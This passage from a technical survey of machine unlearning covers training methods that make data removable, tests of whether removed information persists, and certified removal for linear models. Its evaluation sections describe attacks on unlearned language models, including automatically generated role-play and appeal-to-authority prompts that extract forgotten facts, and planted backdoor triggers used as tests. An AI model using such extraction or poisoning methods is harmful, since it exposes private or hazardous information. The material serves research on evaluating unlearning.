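The edit's main limitation for unlearning is that it doesn't use a forget set. It suppresses memorisation in general, including of text that a retrained model would still recite, and can't remove one person's data while keeping another's. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that it fully removes memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

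### Why natural text is hard to separate

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, compared two kinds of memorised text in a small language model trained on children's stories. In one version, they repeated 100 ordinary stories 128 times during training. In the other, the 100 repeated stories had random strings of tokens attached. They then used two standard methods to find and delete the neurons responsible for the memorisation.

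Integrated gradients removed the random strings effectively and did little damage to the rest of the model. It struggled to remove the ordinary stories, and with both methods, trying to remove the stories harmed general performance more than trying to remove the random strings did. This is probably because a model can memorise an ordinary story partly in the weights it uses for all stories. Ghosal and colleagues prove, for a simplified two-layer linear network, that gradient descent does not reach the solution that stores the memorised content separately. These results suggest that a method that can delete phone numbers or other arbitrary strings may not work on articles, emails or books.

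### Training a network so that part of it can be removed

If ordinary training mixes memories with general abilities, a developer can try to keep them apart from the start. Maini and colleagues did this for images by reserving some neurons for memorisation. Each training image activated its own small subset of these neurons, and the researchers switched off all the reserved neurons after training. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, this reduced the share of mislabelled images to which the network assigned their wrong label from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, but accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%.

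*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that controls which weights each piece of data can change. All the weights still help compute the network's output, but the developer blocks or reduces some of the updates. After training, the developer deletes the part of the network that received the updates from the unwanted data.

In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues directed updates for 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage, and on two virology documents to test whether the ability returned. The loss remained 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.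 Retraining therefore reversed most of the damage, but the model recovered less fully on virology.

Deleting the neurons was not safe, even though it was known where the updates went, because the other weights had adapted to them. For example, suppose a model outputs $g + m$, where both weights start at 0 and every example has the target 1. Ordinary examples can change only $g$, and one repeated example can change only $m$. If training alternates between ordinary examples and the repeated one in small steps, both weights end near 0.5. Deleting $m$ then leaves an output of 0.5, but a model trained without the repeated example would have learned $g = 1$. Ghosal and colleagues saw this co-adaptation in a language model, where deleting the reserved neurons did more harm the longer training had continued. Weights in an ordinary network also adapt to each other, so even knowing exactly which weights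 store an example would not guarantee that deleting them gives the same model as retraining without it.

Ghosal and colleagues propose an alternative, memorisation sinks, in which all text trains a shared set of neurons. Other neurons are reserved as sinks, and each document activates the same subset of them every time it appears in training. The shared neurons keep what many documents have in common. Information specific to one document tends to build up in its sinks, where fewer other documents overwrite it. Because different sinks are active at different times, the shared neurons also depend less on any of them.

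In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, switching off all the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, while keeping the general benefit of training on the repeated stories. The method depends on identifying each repetition of a document. In a smaller test, it still worked when 10% of repetitions were mislabelled but did much worse at 50%. Documents also share sinks, so switching off one document's sinks could affect other documents.

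*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, a method developed at Anthropic. Examples labelled for removal can update only a reserved set of weights. For examples labelled as safe, the method temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. In the model with two weights, this zeroing makes $g$ reach 1. Examples without a clear label train the whole network as usual.

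Shilov and colleagues used gradient masking to make biology removable from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with models trained from scratch without biology articles, and with RMU, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representations of the unwanted material. To test how well the removal lasted, they trained each model on biology text until its loss on that text returned to the baseline. This took 13 million tokens after RMU, 85 million after filtering out biology and 92 million after gradient masking. It also took 92 million when medicine, chemistry and environmental science were filtered out along with biology. Masking slowed training on other topics by 6%.

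By this test, the edited model was about as hard to retrain on biology as a model trained without the labelled articles. But when the two models had the same loss on other topics, the edited model had a higher loss on biology. This may be partly because unlabelled biology text also tends to update the reserved weights, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Absorption helps a developer who wants to remove a whole subject despite imperfect labels. It's a drawback when the request is to delete particular documents, because deleting the reserved weights also removes the influence of documents that should stay.

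The removed data can also indirectly affect the weights that remain, because unlabelled examples train the rest of the network while the reserved weights are active. SISA avoids this by training its models separately. Like SISA, these methods require the developer to plan for removal before training.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) adapts selective masking to models that have already learned the unwanted material. The method applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. During further training, hazardous text updates only designated experts and the router. General text updates the original experts with the designated ones switched off, which is meant to let the hazardous knowledge in the original experts decay. The developer can then remove the designated experts. But the attention layers,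 embeddings and other shared weights stay frozen throughout, so the procedure cannot erase anything they had already learned.

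## Tests of whether the information is gone

Nobody can tell from an ordinary network's weights whether a training example still influences them, so researchers judge an edited model by its behaviour. They examine its predictions on the examples targeted for removal, try to extract what those examples contained, or train the model further and check whether the information returns.

Each test needs a control: the same test on a model retrained without the data. Suppose a language model edited to forget a person still gives that person's birthplace correctly in 30% of attempts. If the retrained model does so in 2%, much of the information is still in the edited model. If the retrained model also reaches 30%, perhaps because the surname hints at the country, the test provides no evidence that any of the information remains.

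### Accuracy and average membership inference

Accuracy on the forget set is the easiest test to run. A score far from the retrained model's, in either direction, shows that a method failed. A matching score is only weak evidence that the information is gone.

Some unlearning methods include a step to match the forget-set error of a model retrained without that data. The full version of SCRUB saves copies of the model during unlearning, then returns to the copy whose error on the forget set is closest to its error on similar images held out of training. This approximates the match without retraining, but only when the forget set resembles the held-out images.

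Membership inference also uses the model's confidence. In a common version, the tester collects the edited model's outputs on forgotten and unseen images, then trains a simple classifier on half of them to tell the two groups apart. The attack's score is the classifier's accuracy on the other half, and guessing would score 50%. If both groups come from the same source, a score well above 50% shows that the model's outputs on forgotten images still differ from those on unseen ones. If the forget set is one person's photographs and the unseen images show other people, the attack may succeed even on a model retrained without those photographs.

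A score near 50% shows only that the forgotten and unseen images have similar scores as groups. Suppose half the forget set consists of easy images, to which retrained models give a confidence score of about 4, and half consists of hard images, which get about 2. If an unlearning method leaves the easy images at 2 and the hard ones at 4, the forgotten and unseen images have the same mix of scores, and no single rule separates them. But someone who knows what each image should score can see that every score is wrong. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, a separate rule for each image correctly identifies it as forgotten or unseen about 98% of the time.

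In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call the two kinds of attack "population attacks" and "per-example attacks". Jia and colleagues' pruning tests, for instance, used a population attack to get their membership scores.

### U-LiRA: a separate test for each example

U-LiRA adapts a likelihood-ratio attack from privacy research to unlearning. For one example, it works as follows:

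1. Train many models on random samples of data that include the example, and apply the unlearning method to each. These are called shadow models.
2. Train as many shadow models without the example.
3. Record the probability $p$ that each model gives the correct label, and convert it to $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This spreads out probabilities close to 1, so that 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6.
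4. Fit a normal distribution to the scores of each group, with mean $\mu_U$ and variance $\sigma_U^2$ for the unlearned models, and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R^2$ for the models trained without the example.
5. Compute the score $s$ of the model under test and compare the heights of the two curves at that point:

$$\Pr(\text{unlearned} \mid s) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_U,\sigma_U^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_U,\sigma_U^2)+\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_R,\sigma_R^2)}.$$

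If this probability exceeds one half, the attacker guesses that the example was in the original training data. Suppose the unlearned models average 3 and the others average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that scores 2.5 has a 73% probability of having been trained on the example. After perfect unlearning, the two curves coincide and the probability is always 50%. KLoM makes a similar comparison for each example but reports a distance instead of a guess.

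Because $\varepsilon$ limits how often an attacker can guess correctly, as described earlier, a successful attack sets a minimum for $\varepsilon$. If an attack correctly tells unlearned models from retrained ones 80% of the time and $\delta$ is negligible, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. A failed attack doesn't show that $\varepsilon$ is below any particular value, since a better attack might succeed.

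Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images. With each unlearning method, they made every classifier forget 40 different sets of 200 images from a single class, producing 10,240 edited models per method. They discarded runs that missed the method's own criteria for success, then used half of the models as shadow models and attacked the rest. Each curve in their results came from 128 models.

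Without unlearning, U-LiRA and the best population attack were both right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB or SPARSITY, the two strongest methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the population attack, so if the population attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would score roughly 58% to 62%. Both methods had therefore removed much of the signal, but less than the population attack, the usual test, suggested. The two attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so a population attack may still be good enough for choosing between methods.

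The models without a given image had also gone through unlearning of other images, so the experiment measured whether the given image left a trace of its own. It would not have detected damage that unlearning does to every model.

For every method, some forgotten images were easier to identify after unlearning than before. The same happened to retained images. After NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set, the attack did better on nearly 70% of the retained images. Hayes and colleagues suggest that further training on the retained images makes the network overfit to them.

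The outcome for an image also varied between runs. For one image, Hayes and colleagues made 100 edited models that differed only in the order of training batches. On average, the attack put the probability that the image had been in the training data above 90%, but it was wrong on ten of the models. Testing one edited model therefore can't establish that the method protects an image.

They then tested PaLM 2, a Google language model, after fine-tuning it on 1,000 ordinary instruction examples and 300 that they wrote themselves: 100 random strings, 100 invented private details and 100 false or hostile answers. They tried to remove one group at a time, by gradient ascent or by further training on the retained examples. For the private details and the false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80%.

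With random strings, by contrast, the attack was much less successful after two further training passes through the retained examples, but by the tenth pass it did as well as it had before unlearning. By then the model assigned the strings a lower probability than a model that had never seen them would, which identified them just as clearly. Hayes and colleagues tried to prevent this by dropping each string from unlearning once it reached its target. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time, partly because unlearning the remaining strings kept pushing the dropped ones past their targets.

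The comparison models in this test were trained without any of the 300 added examples, but each edit was meant to remove the influence of only 100 of them. Some of the measured difference may therefore come from the other 200.

U-LiRA can also miss leftover influence when the scores don't follow a normal distribution. For one CIFAR-10 image with skewed scores, it was right 50.1% of the time, while a version that made no assumption about the shape of the distribution was right 55.6% of the time.

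All these methods fine-tune the network or retrain its last layers. SPARSITY, from Jia and colleagues, comes closest to pruning because it fine-tunes with a penalty on the size of the weights. The results don't cover selective synaptic dampening (SSD) or influence steps. A single influence step would probably underestimate the change needed by more for some examples than for others, because the influence function underestimates the effect of removing an example by an amount that depends on the example's leverage.

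### Planted poison

Testers can also plant examples with a known effect and check whether unlearning removes it. For example, they can add a small patch to some training images and give them all the same wrong label, so that the network learns to give that label whenever the patch appears. A model trained without those images doesn't respond to the patch this way, so the control result is close to zero and easy to predict. If the patch still works after unlearning, the method failed. Passing the test shows only that this one behaviour is gone, and the outputs on other images may still differ from a retrained model's.

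Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues used such tests in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). They trained image classifiers and language models on several kinds of poisoned data, and found that existing unlearning methods, mostly based on fine-tuning, did not remove the effects even with generous compute.

In one test, the tester adds random noise to some training images without changing any labels, and records the noise. After unlearning, the tester measures whether the model's loss is unusually sensitive to changes in the direction of the recorded noise. A model that never saw the noisy images can be unusually sensitive in that direction only by chance, so consistent sensitivity shows that the images still influence the network.

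*MUBox* (2025) found that success at removing poison varied considerably with the type of attack and its settings. One method, PGU, maintained a CIFAR-10 classifier's test accuracy with 2,500 wrongly labelled images but not with 5,000. Warnecke and colleagues' influence updates also failed when there were too many wrong labels.

Retraining is the wrong control if the developer has found only some of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the retrained model learns the same habit from the poison that remains in the training data. The right control is then a model trained only on clean data. They adapted SSD to this problem and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Their result concerns using dampening to remove a shared trigger, and it leaves open whether dampening can remove the influence of one ordinary photograph.

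Poisoned examples are also unusual, and Maini and colleagues' experiments suggest that memorised wrong labels are easier to disturb than correct ones. A method's success at removing poison may therefore overstate how well it removes ordinary examples, while failure is stronger evidence against the method.

### Extraction under varied questioning

A language model that refuses to answer a question, or garbles the answer, can still give it when the question is reworded. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that adding filler text before a question could bring back abilities that unlearning had suppressed. The DEPN experiment with phone numbers showed the same weakness in a pruning method.

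Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft ran a larger test in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on TOFU's 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, then applied six unlearning methods to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presented the study to a wider audience at the end of November.

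Two of the methods leave the weights unchanged and alter only what the model receives along with the question. They scored close to zero on forget quality, the standard measure, when they had to forget 20 authors. The other four methods fine-tune the model. Gupta and colleagues attacked these four after the model had been trained to forget two authors, who were the subject of 40 questions.

Another language model wrote prompts in eight styles, such as role play or an appeal to authority, and revised the ones that failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

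| Model | Forget quality (1 is best) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |

TOFU's forget quality score compares the edited model with one trained without the forgotten authors. The score is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models' outputs. With only 40 questions, such a test can easily miss a real difference, so a score near 1 is weak evidence that the models match.

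The attack rates are also hard to interpret without the rate for a model retrained without the data about the authors. NPO's 72.8% would be nearly perfect if the retrained model scored 70%, but would mean that NPO had removed very little if it scored 10%. The retrained model's rate could be well above zero, because some answers are easy to guess. In Gupta and colleagues' example of a successful attack, the model outputs that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from his name.

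The judge also makes mistakes. A person checked ten of its decisions and agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. Even so, the comparison with the model before unlearning shows that the methods lowered the attack rate by only 3 to 15 percentage points.

Asking the same questions in seven other languages, without adversarial prompting, revealed an answer in 2.95% of 1,116 attempts. The researchers measured these leaks by word overlap instead of the judge model, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

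Asking the same question repeatedly can also reveal more than asking once. Many evaluations make the model choose the most likely token every time, while deployed models usually sample tokens according to their probabilities. *Leak@k* measures how likely forgotten information is to appear in $k$ sampled answers, and found that almost all existing methods left it recoverable this way. If each answer has a 2% chance of revealing the information, 50 answers have a 64% chance of revealing it at least once. This rate also has to be compared with a retrained model's, because a retrained model that guesses correctly 0.5% of the time would give the right answer at least once in 22% of such trials.

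### Looking inside the edited model

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined models that had unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

According to a Chinese press account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some models scored close to 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the option letters and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the full text of each answer. Of 23 edited models, 14 still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

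A model that had never studied cybersecurity would also rank some right answers first, so these rankings alone don't show how much knowledge survived. Changing the models internally gives stronger evidence. In some models, the researchers reset a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some suppressed answers returned to first place. So few neurons are unlikely to hold all those answers.

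For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers removed a single direction in which unlearning had shifted the models' internal signals. The share of right answers ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing one direction could hardly have added hundreds of facts to the models, so they must still have contained much of the knowledge.

### Relearning from other facts

Further training can also reveal hidden knowledge, but training a model on the forgotten facts may teach them again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this by training on some of these facts and testing on others that can't be worked out from them.

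Their definition of removal starts from a fact that is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the fact, the edited weights shouldn't depend on which answer is true. Formally, if $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method, the mutual information $I(U(\theta);Y)$ must be zero.

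This can't be computed for a large model, so the researchers approximate it with an experiment. They make the model unlearn five groups of 157 facts each, then train it further on four of the groups and measure its accuracy on the fifth. The extra training may undo a general suppression of such facts, but it can't teach the model the facts in the fifth group. As a check, the same training should not raise accuracy on the fifth group in a model that never learned any of the facts.

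Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They tested it on the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from different subjects, and a set of questions about hazardous knowledge with overlapping items removed. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the later training and final test, to check that a method removes more than one phrasing of a fact. The three unlearning methods were gradient ascent combined with training on retained text, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They set each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%.

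They define the recovery rate as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after the extra training}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same training}}.$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on facts learned in pretraining. Part of this figure comes from guessing. If the original model scores 80% on questions with four options, a model that guesses at random scores 25%, which is a recovery rate of 31%. At a rate of 88%, the edited model has regained about 83% of the original's advantage over guessing.

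They also fine-tuned the model on randomly generated birth years, which can't be guessed or found elsewhere in the training data, and then made it unlearn them. The results suggest that facts learned in fine-tuning are harder to recover after unlearning than those learned in pretraining. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which add facts by fine-tuning, may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it would be in practice.

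Training on unrelated material can also bring information back. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* found that fine-tuning language models on harmless data made suppressed abilities resurface. Siddiqui and colleagues found that training image classifiers on the retain set alone could reverse the unlearning of individual examples.

### How fast a model relearns

Relearning speed is the number of training steps or examples that an edited model needs to regain what it lost. Deeb and Roger object that this number has no obvious baseline. If accuracy returns after 50 steps, the information may have been hidden, or the facts may be easy to learn. A model retrained without the data provides a baseline. Some methods are designed to make further training difficult, so they may do well on this test without removing the information.

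Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri include this control in *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026). They take image classifiers that have unlearned a whole class and try to restore the class without using any images. They generate random inputs for the network's last layer and keep those that it classifies either very confidently or very uncertainly. Inputs classified confidently keep their labels, and the uncertain ones get the label of the forgotten class. The researchers then retrain only the last layer on these inputs and test the network on real images.

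Their relearning score combines the network's accuracy on the forgotten class with how well it keeps its accuracy on the other classes. They subtract the score of a network retrained without the class, because a network that has learned to distinguish cats, horses and deer has features that also help it distinguish dogs, even if it has never seen a dog.

Dehghani and colleagues tested three network designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. After several leading unlearning methods, the removed class was easy to restore, but only some of these networks restored it more easily than the retrained network did. In the others, the class came back because of features that retraining would also have produced. They point out that even when a class is easier to restore than it is after retraining, this doesn't show that the network remembers particular training images.

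### Does resistance to relearning ask too much?

These results support the common objection that a retrained model may also relearn quickly, so a method can fail a relearning test even when it does everything retraining would. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, add that some tests reteach the model by giving it substantial new information. They also found that results vary considerably between tasks.

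Some researchers now aim for slow relearning itself. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, train an edited classifier or image generator on the forget set again and add up how far its error exceeds the lowest achievable error at each step:

$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[\Phi(\theta_t) - \Phi(\theta^{*})\big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the error on the forget set, $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ steps of relearning and $\theta^{*}$ the weights with the lowest error. They treat a longer delay as better. Their unlearning method therefore uses gradient ascent on the forget set and mixes random noise into the weights, while training on the retain set to protect accuracy.

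The five-number model was trained on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and has to forget the 10. With half the squared error as the loss, a step size of 0.1 and unlimited steps, the delay in relearning the 10 is about 95 from the original weight of 4, 148 from the retrained weight of 2.5, and 2,370 from a weight of −20. Maximising the delay would therefore push the weight far past its retrained value, as gradient ascent does. On real networks, training on the retain set limits the overshoot but doesn't make the retrained model the target.

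The objection is weaker against tests that include a control. In Shilov and colleagues' test on biology and Lee and colleagues' test on Korean, the edited models relearned the material much faster than models trained without it. Retraining would have made the models more resistant to relearning in both cases, so it is reasonable to ask for that resistance.

Deeb and Roger's 88% result shows that the methods failed to remove the facts, but it doesn't measure how closely the methods matched retraining without particular documents. Their test avoids reteaching the model the removed facts, because training on four groups of facts can't teach the fifth. However, their forget sets contained newly written sentences about famous events, not the original web pages. The years of those events appear on many pages, so a model retrained without the new sentences would still have known them.

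How strongly an edited model should resist relearning depends on which of the three goals of removal the developer has. For hazardous knowledge, it is an advantage if the edited model relearns the material more slowly than a model retrained without it. For a privacy request, it is enough for the two models to relearn at the same rate, and unusually strong resistance may reveal which examples the edited model was made to forget.

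Most of this relearning evidence concerns fine-tuning. The closest evidence for influence-based updates is Zhang and colleagues' finding that edited and retrained models responded differently to recovery attacks. The closest evidence for neuron deletion is Cloud and colleagues' virology experiment, in which brief further training reversed most of the deletion's effect.

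## How a certificate of removal is built for simple models

A certificate of removal relies on a proof, because passing a test never proves that the information is gone. The proof sets an upper limit on the distance between the edited weights and the weights that retraining would give. The method also adds enough random noise to hide a difference of that size from anyone who sees the final weights.

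The first part requires a limit on how far the edited weights are from the retrained weights, found without retraining the model. For a convex model, the gradient can provide this limit. If the loss on the retained data has a curvature of at least 0.1 in every direction, the length of its gradient is at least 0.1 times the distance from the minimum. If the gradient has length 0.001 after the edit, the retrained weights are therefore at most 0.01 away.

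Bringing the edited weights close to those of a retrained model isn't enough by itself to certify removal. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each training example uses an input feature that no other example uses, so it alone affects that feature's weight. Without the example, that weight would be exactly zero. An edit that leaves it at 0.001 is very close to retraining, but anyone who sees the 0.001 can tell that the example was in the data.

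### Bounding the leftover gradient

Guo and colleagues certify removal from linear models, such as logistic regression, trained with a penalty on large weights. They edit the model with one Newton step, using the Hessian of the loss on the retained data. The developer can compute most of that Hessian in advance, so the main computation at removal is inverting it, and it has one row per weight.

Because the Newton step is exact for a quadratic loss, in least-squares regression it leaves a gradient of zero on the retained data and needs no noise ($\varepsilon = 0$). For logistic regression, the curvature changes along the way. If $s$ is the step, $H$ the Hessian at its start and $\bar H$ the average Hessian along it, the leftover gradient is

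$$g = (\bar H - H)\,s .$$

Both factors are small when there is plenty of data. The step gets shorter as the number of examples grows, and a short step leaves the curvature little room to change. For inputs of length at most 1, Guo and colleagues prove that removing one of $n$ examples leaves

$$\lVert g\rVert \le \frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2 (n-1)},$$

where $C$ is the longest gradient one example can have, $\gamma$ limits how fast the loss's second derivative can change, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Here the loss is a sum over examples, not an average.

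For logistic regression, $C = 1$ and $\gamma = 1/4$, so the bound is about $1/(\lambda^2 n)$. With a million examples and $\lambda = 0.01$, the bound is 0.01. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, it is 100, which is useless. Stronger regularisation therefore gives a tighter bound, but it can make the model less accurate.

### Hiding it with a random term in the loss

The direction of the leftover gradient can still reveal something about the removed example. To hide this information, Guo and colleagues add a random term $b^{\top}\theta$ to the training loss, where $b$ has one entry per weight, each drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. They draw $b$ once, before training.

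Suppose the loss that contains $b$ has gradient $g$ at the edited weights. If the random term had been $b - g$ instead, the gradient there would be zero, so retraining with that draw of the noise would have produced exactly these weights. If $g$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the two draws are almost equally likely, and an observer who doesn't know $b$ can hardly tell an edited model from a retrained one.

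In the resulting certificate, the leftover gradient may be at most

$$\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)} .$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0.0001$ and $\sigma = 10$, this limit is about 2.3.

The method has to be in place before training, because a model trained without the random term has nothing to hide the leftover gradient.

### A budget for deletions

Each deletion leaves a little more gradient behind, so the developer adds its bound to a running total. When the next deletion would push the total over the limit, the developer retrains from scratch on the remaining data with a new random term. If each deletion adds 0.01, a limit of 2.3 allows about 230 deletions.

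Deleting many examples in one step is faster but uses up more of the budget. The worst-case bound grows in proportion to $m$ when the developer deletes $m$ examples one at a time, but in proportion to $m^2$ when the developer deletes them in a single batch, because the batch method computes the Hessian only once and then takes a longer step. If the bound for one deletion is 0.01, the bound for 100 deletions is 1 when they are made separately and 100 when they are made in one batch.

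These worst-case bounds are very loose. Guo and colleagues also derive a bound that the developer computes from the actual data and step. In a test on telling handwritten 3s from 8s, this bound was several orders of magnitude lower than the worst-case bound, so it allowed far more deletions, but it was still well above the true leftover gradient. Oddly shaped digits required the largest steps and used the most budget, while typical digits used very little.

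A larger $\sigma$ or $\lambda$ also buys more deletions, at the price of accuracy.

### Certified removal on top of deep features

Many image and text classifiers consist of a linear model on top of a fixed network that turns each input into a list of features. If that network was trained on public data that nobody will ask to remove, only the linear part needs a certificate. Guo and colleagues tested this on a million scene images from the LSUN collection, using a feature network trained on a billion Instagram images.

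With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the classifier supported more than 10,000 deletions before retraining. Its accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary model that supported none. These are the times they measured for one removal and for training from scratch:

| Task | One removal | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 0.04 seconds | 15.6 seconds |
| LSUN scenes | 0.48 seconds | 124 seconds |
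| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 0.07 seconds | 61.5 seconds |
| House numbers | 0.27 seconds | 1.5 hours |

The speed-up is large for a single urgent request, but 10,000 separate removals from the LSUN model would take about 80 minutes. A developer who could let the requests accumulate could instead retrain once in two minutes. The certificate also doesn't cover the Instagram images used to train the feature network. If somebody's photograph was among them, removing it from the linear model doesn't remove its influence on the feature network.

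For the house numbers, Guo and colleagues assumed that the feature network's training data might need removing too. They trained this network with differential privacy, which adds enough noise during training that no single example has much effect on the result. The total $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the private network's $\varepsilon$ and the $\varepsilon$ of the linear model's certificate. At a total $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1, with support for ten removals, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy. A network trained entirely with differential privacy, which needs no removal step, reached only 22.7%.

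A certificate applies only if the code follows the proof. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) note in *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime* that Guo and colleagues' published pseudocode seems to leave the penalty term out of the Hessian, although their derivation includes it.

### Adding the noise to the weights

A developer can also train without noise and add it to the weights after the edit. Suppose a proof shows that the edited weights are at most a distance $\Delta$ from the retrained ones. Adding independent Gaussian noise to every weight then gives an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ certificate, for $\varepsilon$ up to 1, if the standard deviation is

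$$\sigma \ge \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)} .$$

With $\Delta = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the square root is about 4.85 and $\sigma$ is about 0.097. The noise vector then has a length of about 1 in a model with 100 weights and about 97 in a model with a million weights. The second length is almost 10,000 times $\Delta$, the distance the noise is meant to mask.

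The noise vector gets so long because the proof limits the size of the remaining error but not its direction. The developer therefore has to add noise in every direction, and the squared lengths of these components add up.

How much harm the noise does depends on the inputs. In a linear model, it changes an input's score by about 0.097 times the input's length. For inputs of length 1, the change is about 0.1, however many weights the model has. An input with a million features of size 1 each has length 1,000, so its score changes by about 97, enough to obscure almost anything the model has learned.

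### How many deletions the bound allows

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) use this rule in *Remember What You Want to Forget*. They assume that the loss on every example has a curvature of at least $\lambda$ in every direction, a gradient no longer than $L$, and a Hessian that changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. After deleting $m$ of $n$ examples with one Newton step, the distance from the retrained weights is at most

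$$\Delta = \frac{2ML^2m^2}{\lambda^3n^2} .$$

With $L = M = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and a million examples, deleting 100 of them gives $\Delta = 0.00002$. Deleting 1,000 gives 0.002, because ten times as many deletions make the bound a hundred times larger. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.01 would make both figures a thousand times larger.

The developer could instead skip the Newton step and use noise to hide the whole distance between the original and retrained weights. That distance grows with $m/n$, whereas the error left by the Newton step grows with $(m/n)^2$. In the worst case, the harm from the noise grows with the length of the noise vector, and so with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights. Keeping the harm below a fixed limit then allows about $n/\sqrt{d}$ deletions without the Newton step and $n/d^{1/4}$ with it. For a million examples and 10,000 weights, these are about 10,000 and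 100,000 deletions, ignoring constants.

The $n/\sqrt{d}$ figure comes from methods based on differential privacy, which don't use the forget set. Sekhari and colleagues left a gap between the upper and lower bounds for these methods, and Huang and Canonne (2023) closed it in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*.

No method, including exact retraining, can guarantee good predictions after deleting almost all the training data. Suppose a model estimates how often a fair coin lands heads from 1,000 tosses, half of them heads. If 200 deletion requests all concern heads, exact retraining gives an estimate of 300 out of 800, or 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%.

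Sekhari and colleagues' certificate compares two outputs of the same noisy procedure, so its reference is a retrained model with noise added. That model may predict much worse than one retrained without noise, so researchers have to measure accuracy separately.

The method doesn't need the retained data when a deletion request arrives, because it stores the Hessian of the full training loss and subtracts the forgotten examples' contribution. But the certificate covers only the weights that the procedure returns. The stored Hessian was computed using the forgotten examples, so a developer who keeps it still holds information about the deleted data.

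Some extra storage of this kind may be unavoidable. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, study methods that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. They show that different datasets can produce the same model but require very different results after the same deletion. For example, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 have a mean of 4, and so do −2 and 10. Removing the 10 should change the mean to 2.5 in the first case and to −2 in the second, but the original mean and the deleted number are not enough to determine which is right.

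### One Newton step or two?

Sekhari and colleagues' bound is useful when there are far more examples than weights. Zou and colleagues study linear models in which the number of weights grows with the number of examples, so removing one example shifts the weights by a distance that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

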